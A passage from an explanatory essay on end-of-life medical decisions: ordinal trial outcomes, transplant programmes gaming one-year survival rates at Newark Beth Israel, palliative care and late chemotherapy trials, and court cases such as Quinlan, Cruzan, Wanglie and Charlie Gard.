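| Of whom in lower severe disability | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Of whom in upper severe disability or better | 8 | 13 | 15 |

An assessment at six months would therefore have made the operation look considerably worse than it was. Even after two years, though, only about 11% of patients in each group had made a good recovery.

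### What an ordered scale leaves open

The investigators had hoped to avoid relying on a single threshold, so their main analysis used a proportional-odds model, which compares the groups' odds at every threshold at once. The odds are the number of patients at or above the threshold divided by the number below it. If surgery improves the odds by about the same factor at every threshold, that factor is a fair summary of its effect across the whole scale.

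In RESCUEicp, the odds of survival were higher with surgery, but the odds of a good recovery were lower. At six months, 147 surgical patients were alive and 54 were dead, while 96 medical patients were alive and 92 were dead. Surgery therefore multiplied the odds of survival by (147/54) ÷ (96/92), or about 2.6. But only 8 of 201 surgical patients had made a good recovery, compared with 13 of 188 medical patients, so the odds of a good recovery were about 0.6 times as high with surgery. No single odds ratio could describe both effects, and the investigators reported each outcome category separately.

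With results like these, a decision depends on how much better each category is than the one below it, and the scale only ranks them. On the six-month figures, someone who thinks survival is worth little without a good recovery could reasonably prefer medical treatment, while someone who values any conscious life would prefer surgery. The twelve-month figures are easier to interpret because surgery was ahead at every threshold. If they are accurate, anyone who accepts the ranking should expect a better outcome with surgery, however large they think the gaps between categories are.

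The scale ranks death as the worst outcome, but many people would rather die than remain in a vegetative state. At twelve months, surgery left 4.5 more patients per 100 in that state and 17.0 more in a better one. A person who considers a vegetative state worse than death would still favour surgery unless one such outcome seemed bad enough to outweigh nearly four of the better ones. If the same person also considers lower severe disability worse than death, surgery produces about 8.5 extra bad outcomes and 13.0 extra good ones per 100 patients. Refusing the operation is then much easier to understand, because one bad outcome would only have to outweigh about one and a half good ones.

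Health economists try to quantify such judgements, though people living with disabilities often rate their lives more highly than others expect. A patient with a swollen brain cannot say what outcome they would accept, so a substitute decision-maker, usually a close relative, has to judge for them, often within hours. That person may later have to decide whether to continue life support.

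## Hospitals judged by survival rates

Relatives can make a sound decision about life support only if doctors tell them what to expect. In 2019, recordings from Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey revealed that transplant doctors had put off discussing this with one patient's family. The doctors feared that the patient's death would lower their heart programme's one-year survival rate and bring in federal regulators. Other hospitals face similar pressure from survival targets, but the evidence is mixed on how often they respond this way.

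### One-year survival and Medicare approval

American hospitals depend on Medicare's approval to run a transplant programme, because many other insurers pay only for transplants at approved programmes. A 2007 rule from CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, tied that approval to how many patients and transplanted organs survived for a year. Statisticians estimated how many deaths to expect, given how ill a programme's patients were. A programme failed if its deaths exceeded the expected number by more than 3, were more than 1.5 times that number, and had less than a 5% probability of being so high by chance.

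The national transplant network, which oversees the allocation of donated organs, used the same thresholds only to decide which programmes to investigate, while CMS used them to approve programmes.

ProPublica reported that more than 20 programmes lost Medicare funding in the decade to 2019 after CMS found deficiencies, and that most of them closed. Another 40 signed agreements to improve and kept their funding. A consultant told ProPublica that such an agreement costs a hospital more than $2 million.

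Newark Beth Israel performed 38 heart transplants in 2018. Six of the patients died within a year, so the one-year survival rate was 84.2%. A seventh death would have lowered it to 81.6%. The national rate, for transplants between January 2016 and June 2018, was 91.5%. At that rate, about 3.2 of the 38 patients would have been expected to die. The table applies the 2007 thresholds to this expected number of deaths.

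| Deaths within a year | One-year survival | Deaths above expected (limit 3) | Ratio to expected (limit 1.5) | Probability by chance (limit 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 38 | 84.2% | 2.8 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 7 of 38 | 81.6% | 3.8 | 2.2 | 4% |

On these figures, the programme would pass with six deaths and fail with seven. The real calculation adjusted for patients' risks and pooled two and a half years of transplants, so one more death might not have made the programme fail. But the example shows how much a single patient could matter to a programme of this size.

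### Darryl Young's year in hospital

Darryl Young, a 61-year-old former truck driver, received a new heart at Newark on 21 September 2018. He suffered brain damage and never woke up. ProPublica's October 2019 account of what followed draws on recordings of staff meetings, medical records, and interviews with relatives and eight current and former employees.

At a meeting in April 2019, the programme's director told colleagues that they needed "to keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum", because the next national report on survival was due then. He advised them not to offer the family comfort care until September, a year after the transplant, and called this "very unethical". He also said that the team hadn't refused any of the family's requests, but hadn't raised the option of withdrawing treatment. The case therefore never became a dispute over who had the legal authority to stop treatment.

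Young had chosen his sister Andrea as his substitute decision-maker. She told ProPublica that she had to ask for every meeting and borrowed neurology textbooks from a library to work out what to ask. According to her and to employees, nobody consulted her about his future care until late July, ten months after the operation. That conversation lasted about ten minutes and did not cover his prognosis in detail. She asked the doctors to continue standard care for the time being, so she might have chosen the same treatment if they had been open with her from the start, but she could not weigh alternatives she did not know about.

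ProPublica found signs that the one-year date had influenced the care of at least four patients. According to one man's medical record, he would stay in hospital until the first anniversary of his transplant, and three people familiar with his case said there was no medical reason for the delay. He believed doctors had kept him in because of his blood pressure, and was grateful for his new heart. In another recording, a surgeon recalled a lung recipient who stayed until day 366, went to a rehabilitation centre and died the same day.

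The hospital replied that selected excerpts from long and complex medical discussions could distort what the speakers meant, and that its programme had consistently met the requirements for funding and certification. It later said that staff had communicated repeatedly with Young's family and told them about his condition, expected course and treatment options.

Federal inspectors found no evidence of this. ProPublica reported in early 2020 that CMS had examined a case whose details matched Young's. Doctors had written "prognosis is not great" in the records in March and "overall prognosis is poor" in June, but the inspectors found nothing to show that anyone had told his next of kin.

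### Protecting the programme for future patients

The director justified the plan by its benefit to other patients. He told colleagues in May 2019 that the plan was unethical but practical, because "you haven't saved anybody if your program gets shut down". The programme had transplanted more than 1,000 hearts, and closing it could have harmed people on its waiting list, at least until they found a place elsewhere.

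This argument might support giving Young intensive treatment if his family agreed, but it is a poor reason for keeping them uninformed. It also assumes that future patients were better off if the programme avoided scrutiny, and the CMS inspection casts doubt on that. Three patients, apparently including Young, suffered brain damage during heart transplants within seven months in 2018, and the causes appear to have been similar. After the first two operations, the hospital's own reports recommended a review of its blood pressure monitoring equipment, but CMS found no evidence of one. The low survival rate may therefore have been a warning of unsafe care, and concealing a death would have weakened that warning.

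CMS concluded in December 2019 that the transplant programme had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", its most serious category of violation. The hospital disputed this and said the inspectors lacked the expertise to work out why patients had been harmed. It changed its policies within days, which was enough for CMS to lift the designation, and later carried out a longer plan of correction. Staff who review the quality of transplants now report to hospital management instead of the programme's leaders.

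Young died on 12 September 2022, almost four years after his transplant. In September 2024 his sister sued the hospital and members of his medical team for malpractice. She alleges that severely low blood pressure during surgery caused his brain damage, and cites the CMS finding that she was not told about his condition. When ProPublica reported the lawsuit the following month, the defendants had not yet responded in court, and the hospital declined to discuss the case. The programme was still operating, and its one-year survival rate for transplants performed between January 2021 and June 2023 was below the national average.

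### Deaths around day 30

Researchers have tested whether other hospitals delay deaths to meet a target by studying a more common measure, the share of patients who die within 30 days of surgery. If doctors keep some patients alive until day 30 and then withdraw treatment, deaths should rise soon after that day.

Maxwell, Wong and colleagues' *Temporal changes in survival after cardiac surgery* (2014) found such a rise in deaths among more than 595,000 US heart surgery admissions between 2005 and 2009. Patients still in hospital on day 30 had about a 1% chance of dying by the next day, compared with 0.63 to 0.81% on each day of the previous week, according to Medical Xpress' *Spike in postoperative cardiac surgery deaths may be linked to 30-day survival* (2014). The difference is roughly two to four extra deaths per 1,000 of these patients. The researchers knew of no medical explanation,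 but they had no record of why each patient died when they did. The confidence interval for when the rise began ran from day 20 to day 35, so it may not have begun at day 30.

In 2017, Hua and colleagues looked for the same pattern among coronary bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York. They found no increase in deaths immediately after day 30.

*Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity* (Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,725,291 surgical admissions of all kinds at 158 hospitals in 2010 and 2011. It compared each hospital's death rates on days 26 to 30 with those on days 31 to 35 and found no significant increase at any hospital.

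This result is less reassuring than the number of patients suggests. Because they were testing 158 hospitals, Qiu and colleagues required a probability of 0.00029 or less to call an increase significant. Their description suggests that each test compared five daily death rates with five others. There are only 252 ways to divide ten rates into two groups of five, so the lowest possible probability was 2/252, or about 0.008, even if every later day had been worse than every earlier one. If that is how they ran the tests, no hospital could have shown a significant increase.

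They also saw no sharp change around day 30 when they plotted survival for all the hospitals together. That is better evidence against a large national effect, but a small rise among heart patients would be hard to see in a graph of every kind of surgery. The data also excluded deaths after discharge. The three studies leave it uncertain whether hospitals commonly delay deaths past day 30, and none could have detected a practice that affected only a few patients.

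### What counts as a death after surgery

Doctors raised the same concern in late 2014, when they appealed against two measures of deaths after coronary bypass surgery. The National Quality Forum, a private body that endorses health care measures, had approved both. In the forum's *Measure 2558 Appeals Letters*, one doctor wrote that surgical staff had told palliative care colleagues to "not come until 30 days after surgery". Another objected that a patient who chose comfort care and died peacefully on day 11 would count as a failure.

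*Appeals on CABG Surgery Measures* (Winkler, Lyzenga and colleagues, 2015) records the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' reply that its measure counted every death before discharge, however late, as well as deaths outside hospital within 30 days. Surgeons therefore had no reason to keep a patient on life support until day 30 and then stop. This is a good answer for patients who stay in the same hospital, but a hospital could still avoid recording a death by transferring a dying patient elsewhere after day 30.

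The other measure, from CMS, counted only deaths within 30 days, so the society's reply does not apply to it. Its developers argued that a fixed period makes hospitals easier to compare, because they differ in how soon they can transfer patients to other facilities. They also said hospitals did not yet collect patient-reported outcomes routinely enough to use them instead of deaths.

Surgeons may also continue treatment for reasons unrelated to survival statistics. In one survey, 912 surgeons considered a hypothetical patient who had a stroke during a high-risk operation and asked to stop life support a week later. Sixty-three per cent said they would be unlikely to agree, and surgeons were more reluctant if their own error had caused the stroke. About a quarter said they worried about performance measures, but this share was almost the same among surgeons who would withdraw life support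 and those who would not.

### Turning down patients and organs

A hospital can also protect its survival rate by choosing which patients to treat. Suppose a very ill person has a 30% chance of living another year without a transplant and a 75% chance with one. The operation would more than double the person's chance of surviving the year, but a programme that accepted many such patients would fall well below the national survival rate. If it turns them away and they die, their deaths do not count in its one-year rate.

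Risk adjustment is meant to remove this incentive by raising the expected number of deaths for sicker patients. It works only as well as the records capture what makes a patient risky, and only if surgeons trust it.

Turning away one candidate for a heart does not necessarily lead to an extra death, because another patient will usually receive the organ. But if every programme rejects an imperfect organ, it goes to waste. *CMS Removes Outcomes Requirement for Transplant Center Re-approval* (2019), a statement from the American Society of Transplant Surgeons, reports that CMS concluded its own rules had led some programmes to avoid certain patients and caused organs to be discarded.

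Several states publish hospitals' death rates for heart care, and evidence on the effects is mixed. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* cites earlier studies which found that doctors in those states were less likely to reopen the blocked artery when a heart attack left patients in shock. In California, however, bypass patients were just as ill in 2006 as in 2003, when public reporting began, and deaths in the highest-risk group fell by 26%, according to Medical Xpress' *Study finds public reporting of heart-bypass surgery outcomes in California* (2010).

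Publishing death rates may also improve care. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, identified 22 studies of how public reporting affected mortality. Twelve found a reduction, seven found no significant effect, two had mixed results and one found an increase. Studies that follow only patients who had an operation can miss harm to patients surgeons turned away. The study that found an increase, by Dranove and colleagues, avoided this problem by following heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery, though its evidence for higher mortality was marginal.

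### Changes to the transplant measures

On 30 September 2019, CMS published *Regulatory Provisions to Promote Program Efficiency, Transparency, and Burden Reduction*, a rule that removed the survival test for transplant programmes seeking re-approval. New programmes still had to meet the survival standard. CMS said it expected more transplants and fewer discarded organs. Some commenters feared that CMS would no longer notice failing programmes. CMS replied that survival figures would remain public and that it would still inspect programmes and investigate complaints.

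Others had suggested improving the measures instead, such as by tracking long-term results and survival on the waiting list. CMS declined, but the national transplant network later broadened its own measures. By 2025 it was reviewing programmes on four: organ survival in the first 90 days, organ survival from then until one year, the rate at which programmes accept suitable organs, and deaths among patients awaiting a transplant. The network can now review a programme for turning down too many organs, even if its recipients do well. But none of the four measures records brain function, so a patient in Young's condition would still count as a success at one year.

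In July 2025 Medicare also began a six-year payment trial in about half of US kidney transplant hospitals. Hospitals can earn up to 60 of 100 points for the number of transplants they perform, 20 for accepting organs and 20 for how long the transplanted kidneys last. High-scoring hospitals can receive up to $15,000 for each Medicare transplant, while low-scoring ones may eventually have to pay up to $2,000. This gives hospitals a strong reason to accept more patients and imperfect kidneys, with a smaller reward for keeping those kidneys working.

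## What trials found about treatment near the end of life

Doctors and families often continue treating a dying patient because they hope more days in intensive care or another round of chemotherapy will prolong life. Few trials have tested this by randomly assigning dying patients to more or less treatment. Most of the evidence comes from trials that added something else, such as better information or earlier attention to symptoms, and from studies that followed patients until they died.

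### Better information for doctors

SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, enrolled 9,105 adults with life-threatening illnesses at five American teaching hospitals. Forty-seven percent of them died within six months.

The investigators only observed for the first two years. Connors, Dawson and colleagues (1995) reported in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* that only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the emergency attempt to restart a stopped heart. Doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of death. Of the patients who died, 38% had spent at least ten days in intensive care. Relatives reported that half of the conscious patients who died in hospital had been in moderate to severe pain at least half the time.

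The investigators then tried to fix this with better information. In a second stage with 4,804 patients, they randomly assigned groups of doctors, organised by specialty, to usual practice or extra help. Doctors assigned to extra help received estimates of each patient's chance of surviving up to six months, likely result from CPR and likely disability after two months. A specially trained nurse also met repeatedly with patients, families and staff to find out what patients wanted, encourage pain control and help them plan.

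The extra help improved almost nothing. Among patients who received it, 40% discussed CPR with their doctor, compared with 37% in the other group. Both groups spent about the same time in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death (adjusted ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.07). Reported pain was, if anything, slightly worse with the extra help (1.15, interval 1.00 to 1.33). Doctors may have been a little better at knowing which patients wanted to avoid CPR (1.22, interval 0.99 to 1.49), but they did not write orders to withhold it any earlier.

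Critics suggested that the nurses were too easy to ignore, that the approach was too polite, or that it started too late in each illness. Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000) examined ten such explanations in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* and found none sufficient. Several of these researchers had worked on SUPPORT, so they were partly judging their own design. But a companion paper, *Rethinking Fundamental Assumptions* (Lynn, Arkes and colleagues, 2000), questioned the study's premise that better individual decisions would change care. It argued that hospital routines and social expectations may have more influence than a patient's stated wishes, and that changing routine practice or payment might work better. This is plausible because *Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses* notes that most intensive care units treat aggressively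 by default when people are unsure what to do.

### Palliative care soon after diagnosis

Palliative care aims to relieve symptoms and distress and to help patients make decisions. Doctors traditionally offered it late, when other treatment had failed. In *Early Palliative Care for Patients with Metastatic Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer*, Temel, Greer and colleagues (2010) tested whether starting it much sooner would help.

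Researchers enrolled 151 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston within eight weeks of their being diagnosed with lung cancer that had spread. All continued ordinary cancer treatment, and about half were randomly assigned to also see a palliative care doctor or nurse within three weeks and then at least monthly until death. At these visits, staff assessed physical symptoms and mood, discussed the patient's goals and helped with decisions about treatment. Patients in this group averaged four visits in the first 12 weeks. Ten patients in the other group also saw the palliative team in that time, mostly for help with symptoms.

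After 12 weeks, average quality of life was 98.0 in the palliative care group and 91.5 in the standard group, on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 136 (difference 6.5, interval 0.5 to 12.4). In the palliative care group, 16% had symptoms of depression, compared with 38% of the standard group, although similar shares of both groups had started antidepressants. Anxiety did not clearly differ. Patients and staff knew who was getting the extra care, which may have influenced the answers.

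Temel and colleagues counted end-of-life care as aggressive if a patient had chemotherapy in the last 14 days of life, never entered hospice (comfort-focused care for people close to death), or entered it three days or less before dying. Among patients who died, 33% of the palliative care group had aggressive care, compared with 54% of the standard group. Two of the three criteria concern hospice, so the 21-point difference does not measure late chemotherapy alone.

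Surprisingly, patients in the palliative care group also lived longer, with a median survival of 11.6 months compared with 8.9. Temel and colleagues suggested that better mood and quality of life might have prolonged survival, or that patients might have received chemotherapy more appropriately. But survival was not the trial's main outcome, and in a trial of 151 people, a few earlier or later deaths can change the median considerably.

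### Quality of life in later trials

Later trials mostly confirm that palliative care improves quality of life, but by less than in Boston. *Advances in End-of-Life Care in Canada*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies by Cui and colleagues that found an average improvement of 0.14 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.22). That would be about 2 points on the questionnaire used in Boston, where the improvement was 6.5 points. According to *Nursing Roles in Early Integration of Palliative and Supportive Care*, a 2025 review titled *Timing Matters* covered 41 randomised trials, 32 of which found a significant clinical benefit. That count gives little indication of how large the benefit was, and the trials differed widely in when and how often patients received palliative care.

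Results also vary over time within trials. *Quality of life for patients with advanced gastrointestinal cancer* reports a trial of home-based palliative care in 118 patients, where the benefit was clear only at 24 weeks, at 13 points (interval 5.7 to 20.2). A Korean trial of 144 patients, *Early Integrated Palliative Care in Patients With Advanced Cancer*, found better quality of life at the second of three assessments but not at the first or third. Late assessments can be misleading because patients who have died cannot answer.

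The largest recent trial compared two ways of delivering palliative care, rather than testing whether it works. Temel's group assigned 1,250 people with advanced lung cancer to monthly palliative care visits by video or in person, and quality of life after 24 weeks was equivalent in the two groups, according to *Highlights of ASCO 2024*.

### Survival in later trials

Two trials published in 2024 with survival as their main outcome had conflicting results. *Early Incorporation to Palliative Care (EPC)* (Allende, Turcott and colleagues, 2024) reports the PACO trial in Mexican patients with advanced lung cancer. *Early palliative care and overall survival* (Adenis, Da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports the French EPIC trial in patients with cancer of the oesophagus, stomach, pancreas or bile ducts. The table compares their results with those of the Boston trial.

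| Trial | Patients | Median survival, early palliative care | Median survival, standard care | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, lung cancer | 151 | 11.6 months | 8.9 months | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.88) |
| PACO, lung cancer | 146 | 18.1 months | 10.5 months | 0.67 (0.43 to 0.97) |
| EPIC, upper digestive cancers | 470 | 7.0 months | 8.6 months | 1.04 (0.86 to 1.26) |

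PACO's groups differed in ways that make it a weaker confirmation of the Boston result than it appears. Nine patients in the standard group had no chemotherapy, compared with three in the palliative care group, and untreated patients lived a median of only 1.1 months. When Allende and colleagues adjusted for treatment and fitness, the survival benefit was no longer statistically significant. If palliative care helped more people start chemotherapy, that would be a real benefit, but they would have lived longer because they had more cancer treatment. The palliative care group also included more patients known to have a genetic mutation associated with much longer survival (14 compared with 8).

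EPIC was more than three times as large as either of the other trials. Its investigators designed it to detect a 25% reduction in the death rate, according to their 2023 conference report, *Early palliative care for patients with metastatic upper gastrointestinal cancers*. About a third of the palliative care group missed some planned visits, and about a quarter of the standard group had at least one palliative care visit. Both would have made a benefit harder to detect. Even so, the confidence interval makes a benefit as large as the one in the Boston trial very unlikely in these cancers.

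Other trials also had mixed results. In a trial of 136 patients, median survival was 289 days for those who began palliative care in an emergency department and 132 days for those who received usual care, but chance could explain the difference. *Individualized approach to palliative care integration* reports that in ENABLE III, an American trial, one-year survival was 63% for patients who began palliative care soon after diagnosis and 48% for those who began about three months later. Survival over the whole follow-up did not differ significantly. In a Chinese trial of 328 people with cancers of the oesophagus or stomach, those given early nutritional and psychological support lived longer, according to The ASCO Post's *Early integration of nutritional and psychological interventions*. Help with eating may be especially important in these cancers.

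Other trials have given little support to Temel and colleagues' suggestion that patients lived longer because they felt better. PACO found longer survival without better quality of life, and ENABLE III found no difference in quality of life either. The emergency department trial found better quality of life without a clear gain in survival. Early palliative care probably makes patients feel somewhat better, but it is unclear whether it lengthens life.

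GeriPal's *Legacy of SUPPORT 15 years later* criticizes much of the medical world for still thinking it has to choose between palliative care and prolonging life. These trials are good evidence against that view, since none showed that patients who received palliative care died sooner, although EPIC could have missed a modest harm. But the trials added palliative care to cancer treatment, so they do not show that a patient loses nothing by giving up that treatment. Someone offered an effective but toxic drug may still have to choose between more time and more comfort.

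### Chemotherapy in the last months

When a cancer has spread and earlier drugs have stopped working, doctors often give more chemotherapy, hoping to ease symptoms. Prigerson and colleagues (2015), in *Chemotherapy Use, Performance Status, and Quality of Life*, followed 312 such patients at six American clinics until they died. About half were on chemotherapy when they enrolled, a median of 3.8 months before death. After each patient died, caregivers rated the patient's physical and mental distress in the last week of life.

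Among patients who had symptoms but could still walk about freely, the odds of a better last week of life were about a third as high for those on chemotherapy (odds ratio 0.35, interval 0.17 to 0.75). Among sicker patients there was no clear difference. After adjustment for fitness and clinic, chemotherapy was not clearly associated with longer survival. These results were worrying because guidelines recommended chemotherapy for the fitter patients, who were supposed to tolerate it best.

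The study cannot show that chemotherapy caused the distress, because patients and doctors chose who received it. *Chemotherapy use and quality of life in cancer patients* reports that those on chemotherapy were younger and better educated. They may also have differed in other ways, such as how hard they found it to accept dying. The ratings also covered only one week. A patient could have had two better months because of chemotherapy and then a worse final week.

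Another problem is that the study enrolled 661 people but analysed only those who died before it ended. This left out anyone still alive, perhaps because chemotherapy had worked. Bach, Schrag and Begg (2004) had warned in *Resurrecting treatment histories of dead patients* that looking back from death can badly distort the picture of how doctors treat the dying. The distortion may be small here, since The ASCO Post's *Study Shows Palliative Chemotherapy in Patients With End-Stage Cancer Did Not Improve* reports that patients on chemotherapy at enrolment were no more or less likely to die during the study. But the study recruited patients between 2002 and 2008, before many current cancer drugs existed.

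In a commentary quoted in ecancer's *Chemotherapy and quality of life at the end of life*, the cancer doctor Charles Blanke and his colleague Erik Fromme opposed a ban on chemotherapy near death. They proposed making no active treatment the default when a doctor suspects a patient will die within six months. That default is sensible for drugs with a poor record, provided patients know they can ask for something else.

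### Late treatment as a quality measure

Insurance records show when patients had chemotherapy or entered intensive care or hospice, so researchers can study these events without questioning dying patients. In 2003, after consulting patients, bereaved relatives and experts, Craig Earle and colleagues proposed using such records to judge the quality of cancer care. By 2009 the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), the main professional body for US cancer doctors, had its own quality measures, which Temel and colleagues cited for their definition of aggressive care. Medicare later began scoring doctors on what share of their patients who died of cancer had received chemotherapy in the last 14 days of life, with lower shares scoring better.

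One objection to judging clinics by their rate of late chemotherapy is that some patients want it. The measure counts against a clinic when a patient who understands the odds chooses another round, and in its favour when it refuses a patient who wanted one. Requests are not always well informed, though. Blanke and Fromme write that many patients feel immense pressure to continue, and Cox, in *Use and misuse of chemotherapy at the end of life*, suggests that doctors may find it easier to order the next dose than to admit that treatment has failed. Those are good reasons for doctors and patients to talk honestly, but a low rate of late chemotherapy does not show that they did.

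These measures also leave out patients who survive because of late treatment. Suppose two clinics each have 100 patients who will die within two weeks if untreated. One clinic treats them all. Thirty live for another year, and the 70 who die within the two weeks count against the clinic. The other clinic treats nobody and gets a perfect score, although all 100 of its patients die.

Few patients this ill would have recovered with older chemotherapy, but newer drugs make the example less far-fetched. *Illness trajectories of incurable solid cancers* (Geijteman, Kuip and colleagues, 2024) describes patients who improve dramatically for a time or respond for years, and others who decline quickly. Doctors often cannot predict which will happen. According to *Systemic Anticancer Treatment Near the End of Life*, ASCO advises stopping cancer drugs in very frail patients whom earlier treatment has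 not helped, but allows exceptions, such as for tumours with a mutation that predicts a response.

The same review reports that between 20% and 50% of patients with advanced cancer receive cancer drugs in their last 30 days of life. In a Norwegian trial of palliative care, *PALLiative care in ONcology (PALLiON)*, the figure was 13%. Comparing clinics on this rate can still be useful if nobody expects it to be zero. A clinic with a much higher rate than others treating similar patients should be able to explain why.

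Checking whether each patient's treatment matched their wishes would be more direct, but it requires that someone asked the patient and recorded the answer where other staff can find it. In the Boston trial, among patients whose resuscitation wishes were recorded anywhere, the outpatient record included them for 53% of the palliative care group and 28% of the standard group.

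## Disputes over who decides when life support ends

When an unconscious patient has left no clear instructions, someone else has to decide on the patient's behalf, and doctors, officials or judges may object. Darryl Young's sister in Newark never learned enough to weigh her options, but the families in four well-known court cases knew what they wanted and met opposition.

| Patient | Who wanted to stop life support | Who objected | Result |
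|---|---|---|---|
| Karen Ann Quinlan, 1976 | Her father | Her doctors, the hospital and the state | Her father could have the respirator withdrawn if doctors and an ethics committee agreed |
| Nancy Cruzan, 1990 | Her parents | The state of Missouri | Missouri could demand strong evidence of her own wishes |
| Helga Wanglie, 1991 | The hospital | Her husband and children | Her husband gained authority to decide, and treatment continued |
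| Charlie Gard, 2017 | The hospital | His parents | The hospital could withdraw the ventilator |

### Families who wanted to stop

In April 1975 Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 21, stopped breathing for at least two 15-minute periods, for reasons doctors never established. The lack of oxygen left her in a persistent vegetative state, in which a person sleeps and wakes but shows no awareness. Her father asked a court to make him her guardian, with the power to have her respirator removed. Her doctors objected that she was not brain-dead and that removing the respirator would breach medical standards. State officials argued that removing it would be homicide.

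The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Quinlan still had a right to refuse treatment even though she could not exercise it herself, according to the abridged opinion in the Center for Practical Bioethics' *Matter of Quinlan* (2021). The judges reasoned that the state's interest in preserving life weakens as treatment becomes more invasive and the chance of recovery fades. They considered her past remarks to friends too weak as evidence, but let her family judge what she would have chosen, partly because they believed most people would make the same choice. Nobody would face legal liability for withdrawing the respirator if her doctors and a hospital ethics committee agreed that she had no reasonable possibility of regaining awareness.

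Medical experts had expected her to die soon without the respirator, and none would predict that she could live more than a year. Doctors weaned her off it in May 1976. She lived until June 1985, breathing on her own and fed through a tube.

Nancy Cruzan went without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes after a car crash in January 1983 and entered a vegetative state. She could breathe unaided but was fed through a tube, and doctors thought she might live another thirty years. Her parents wanted to stop the tube feeding. About a year before the crash, she had told a housemate that she would not want to live as a "vegetable", but Missouri's highest court required "clear and convincing" evidence of her wishes and did not think this was enough.

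In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Constitution allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence that an incompetent patient would have wanted life support withdrawn. The majority assumed that a competent adult has a right to refuse even food and water through a tube, but accepted that a state could guard against relatives who misjudge or ignore what the patient would have wanted. They also reasoned that new evidence or a medical advance may allow doctors to correct a mistaken decision to continue treatment, while nobody can reverse a death.

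Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that a mistake in either direction is irrevocable for the patient. Someone kept alive against her wishes cannot get those years back. His argument is strong, but later events partly supported the majority. EBSCO's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* reports that Missouri courts accepted new evidence of Cruzan's wishes. She died 12 days after a judge let her family stop the feeding, according to Time's *Life And Death*. By then she had been in a vegetative state for nearly eight years.

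### A hospital that wanted to stop

Helga Wanglie, an 86-year-old retired teacher in Minneapolis, broke her hip in December 1989. Her lungs failed the next month, and she spent several months on a respirator, conscious and able to recognise her family. In May 1990 her heart stopped, and doctors restarted it too late to prevent permanent unconsciousness.

Helga Wanglie's doctors at Hennepin County Medical Center wanted to turn off her respirator, but her husband Oliver and their two children refused. "Only He who gave life has the right to take life," Oliver said in the Los Angeles Times' *Hospital or Family* (1991). He added that she had often told him she did not want her life ended, even in a coma. The hospital's ethics consultant, Steven Miles, replied that the family first mentioned such statements after the hospital announced it was going to court. She had left no written instructions.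 Her insurers were paying, so neither side made cost the issue.

The hospital asked the court to appoint an independent guardian, while Oliver Wanglie asked for the role himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospital Asks Court to OK Turning Off Respirator*. In July 1991 the judge chose him. She decided only who should speak for Helga Wanglie, not whether doctors must provide treatment they consider useless. Helga Wanglie died of infection and organ failure three days later.

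### Parents who wanted another treatment

Charlie Gard was born in August 2016 with a rare inherited disease that deprives cells of energy. By the following spring he was deaf, had severe epilepsy and brain damage, and could not breathe unaided or move his limbs. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London asked the High Court for permission to withdraw his ventilator. His parents had raised about £1.2 million to take him to the United States for an experimental treatment called nucleoside therapy. The therapy had helped some patients with a related disease that rarely affects the brain, but nobody had tried it on a person, or even a mouse, with Charlie's mutation.

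The hospital had considered trying the therapy itself in January 2017, but abandoned the plan after he had more seizures. His parents said they would not fight to preserve his existing quality of life. They wanted a three-month trial and said they would accept the end of life support if he did not improve. So the dispute was mainly about his chance of improvement, and less about whether his life at that point was worth prolonging.

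English law required the judge to decide what was in the child's best interests, starting from a strong presumption in favour of prolonging life. Francis (2017), in *Great Ormond Street Hospital v Yates & Ors*, ruled for the hospital. The American specialist who had offered the therapy thought it had a low but not zero chance of helping Charlie's brain. He accepted that he could not tell whether the chance of meaningful recovery was small or vanishingly small. Every other expert, including one the parents had instructed, thought further treatment would be futile.

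The evidence about pain was less certain. One of the hospital's specialists believed Charlie probably felt pain, but a nurse who had spent more than 200 hours with him said it was impossible to know. The brain damage that made the therapy hopeless also made it harder to establish that he was suffering. This uncertainty would have mattered more if his parents had wanted to keep him alive in the same condition indefinitely.

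The parents lost appeals in Britain and at the European Court of Human Rights, while President Trump and the Vatican took an interest in the case. In July the American specialist finally travelled to London to examine Charlie. New scans showed that in some places he had no muscle left, and his parents accepted that nothing could help him. In *Gard (A Child), Re*, Francis (2017) then confirmed the April ruling, and Charlie died a few days later. Francis rejected the claim that the health service had decided the boy's fate. He said the hospital went to court because it lacked that power. He also recommended mediation in all such cases, even if it only helped each side understand the other.

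### Three standards for deciding

Following a patient's stated wishes gives the patient the most control. But a 2017 review of American studies found that only about 37% of adults had completed an advance directive, a document that records wishes about treatment or appoints someone to decide. Stated wishes may also be too vague for the situation that arises. Cruzan's remark about living as a "vegetable", for example, did not mention feeding tubes. People also sometimes change their minds once they are ill.

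When a patient has left no clear instructions, a relative can try to choose as the patient would have, which lawyers call substituted judgment. Relatives can draw on decades of conversations and knowledge of the patient's character, as Quinlan's father did, but they may also mistake their own hopes, beliefs or exhaustion for the patient's wishes. Substituted judgment cannot help with an infant such as Charlie Gard, who had never formed a view about medical treatment.

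Judges then turn to the patient's best interests, which can include comfort, pleasure, relationships and length of life. This standard protects patients from relatives who choose badly, but judges may substitute their own values for the patient's. It is especially hard to apply to someone who is permanently unconscious. *Dying too soon or living too long?* describes a line of English cases in which judges reasoned that such a patient has no interests, so treatment is futile. That reasoning overlooks that the person's past wishes may still matter, for example if they believed permanent unconsciousness would be worse than death.

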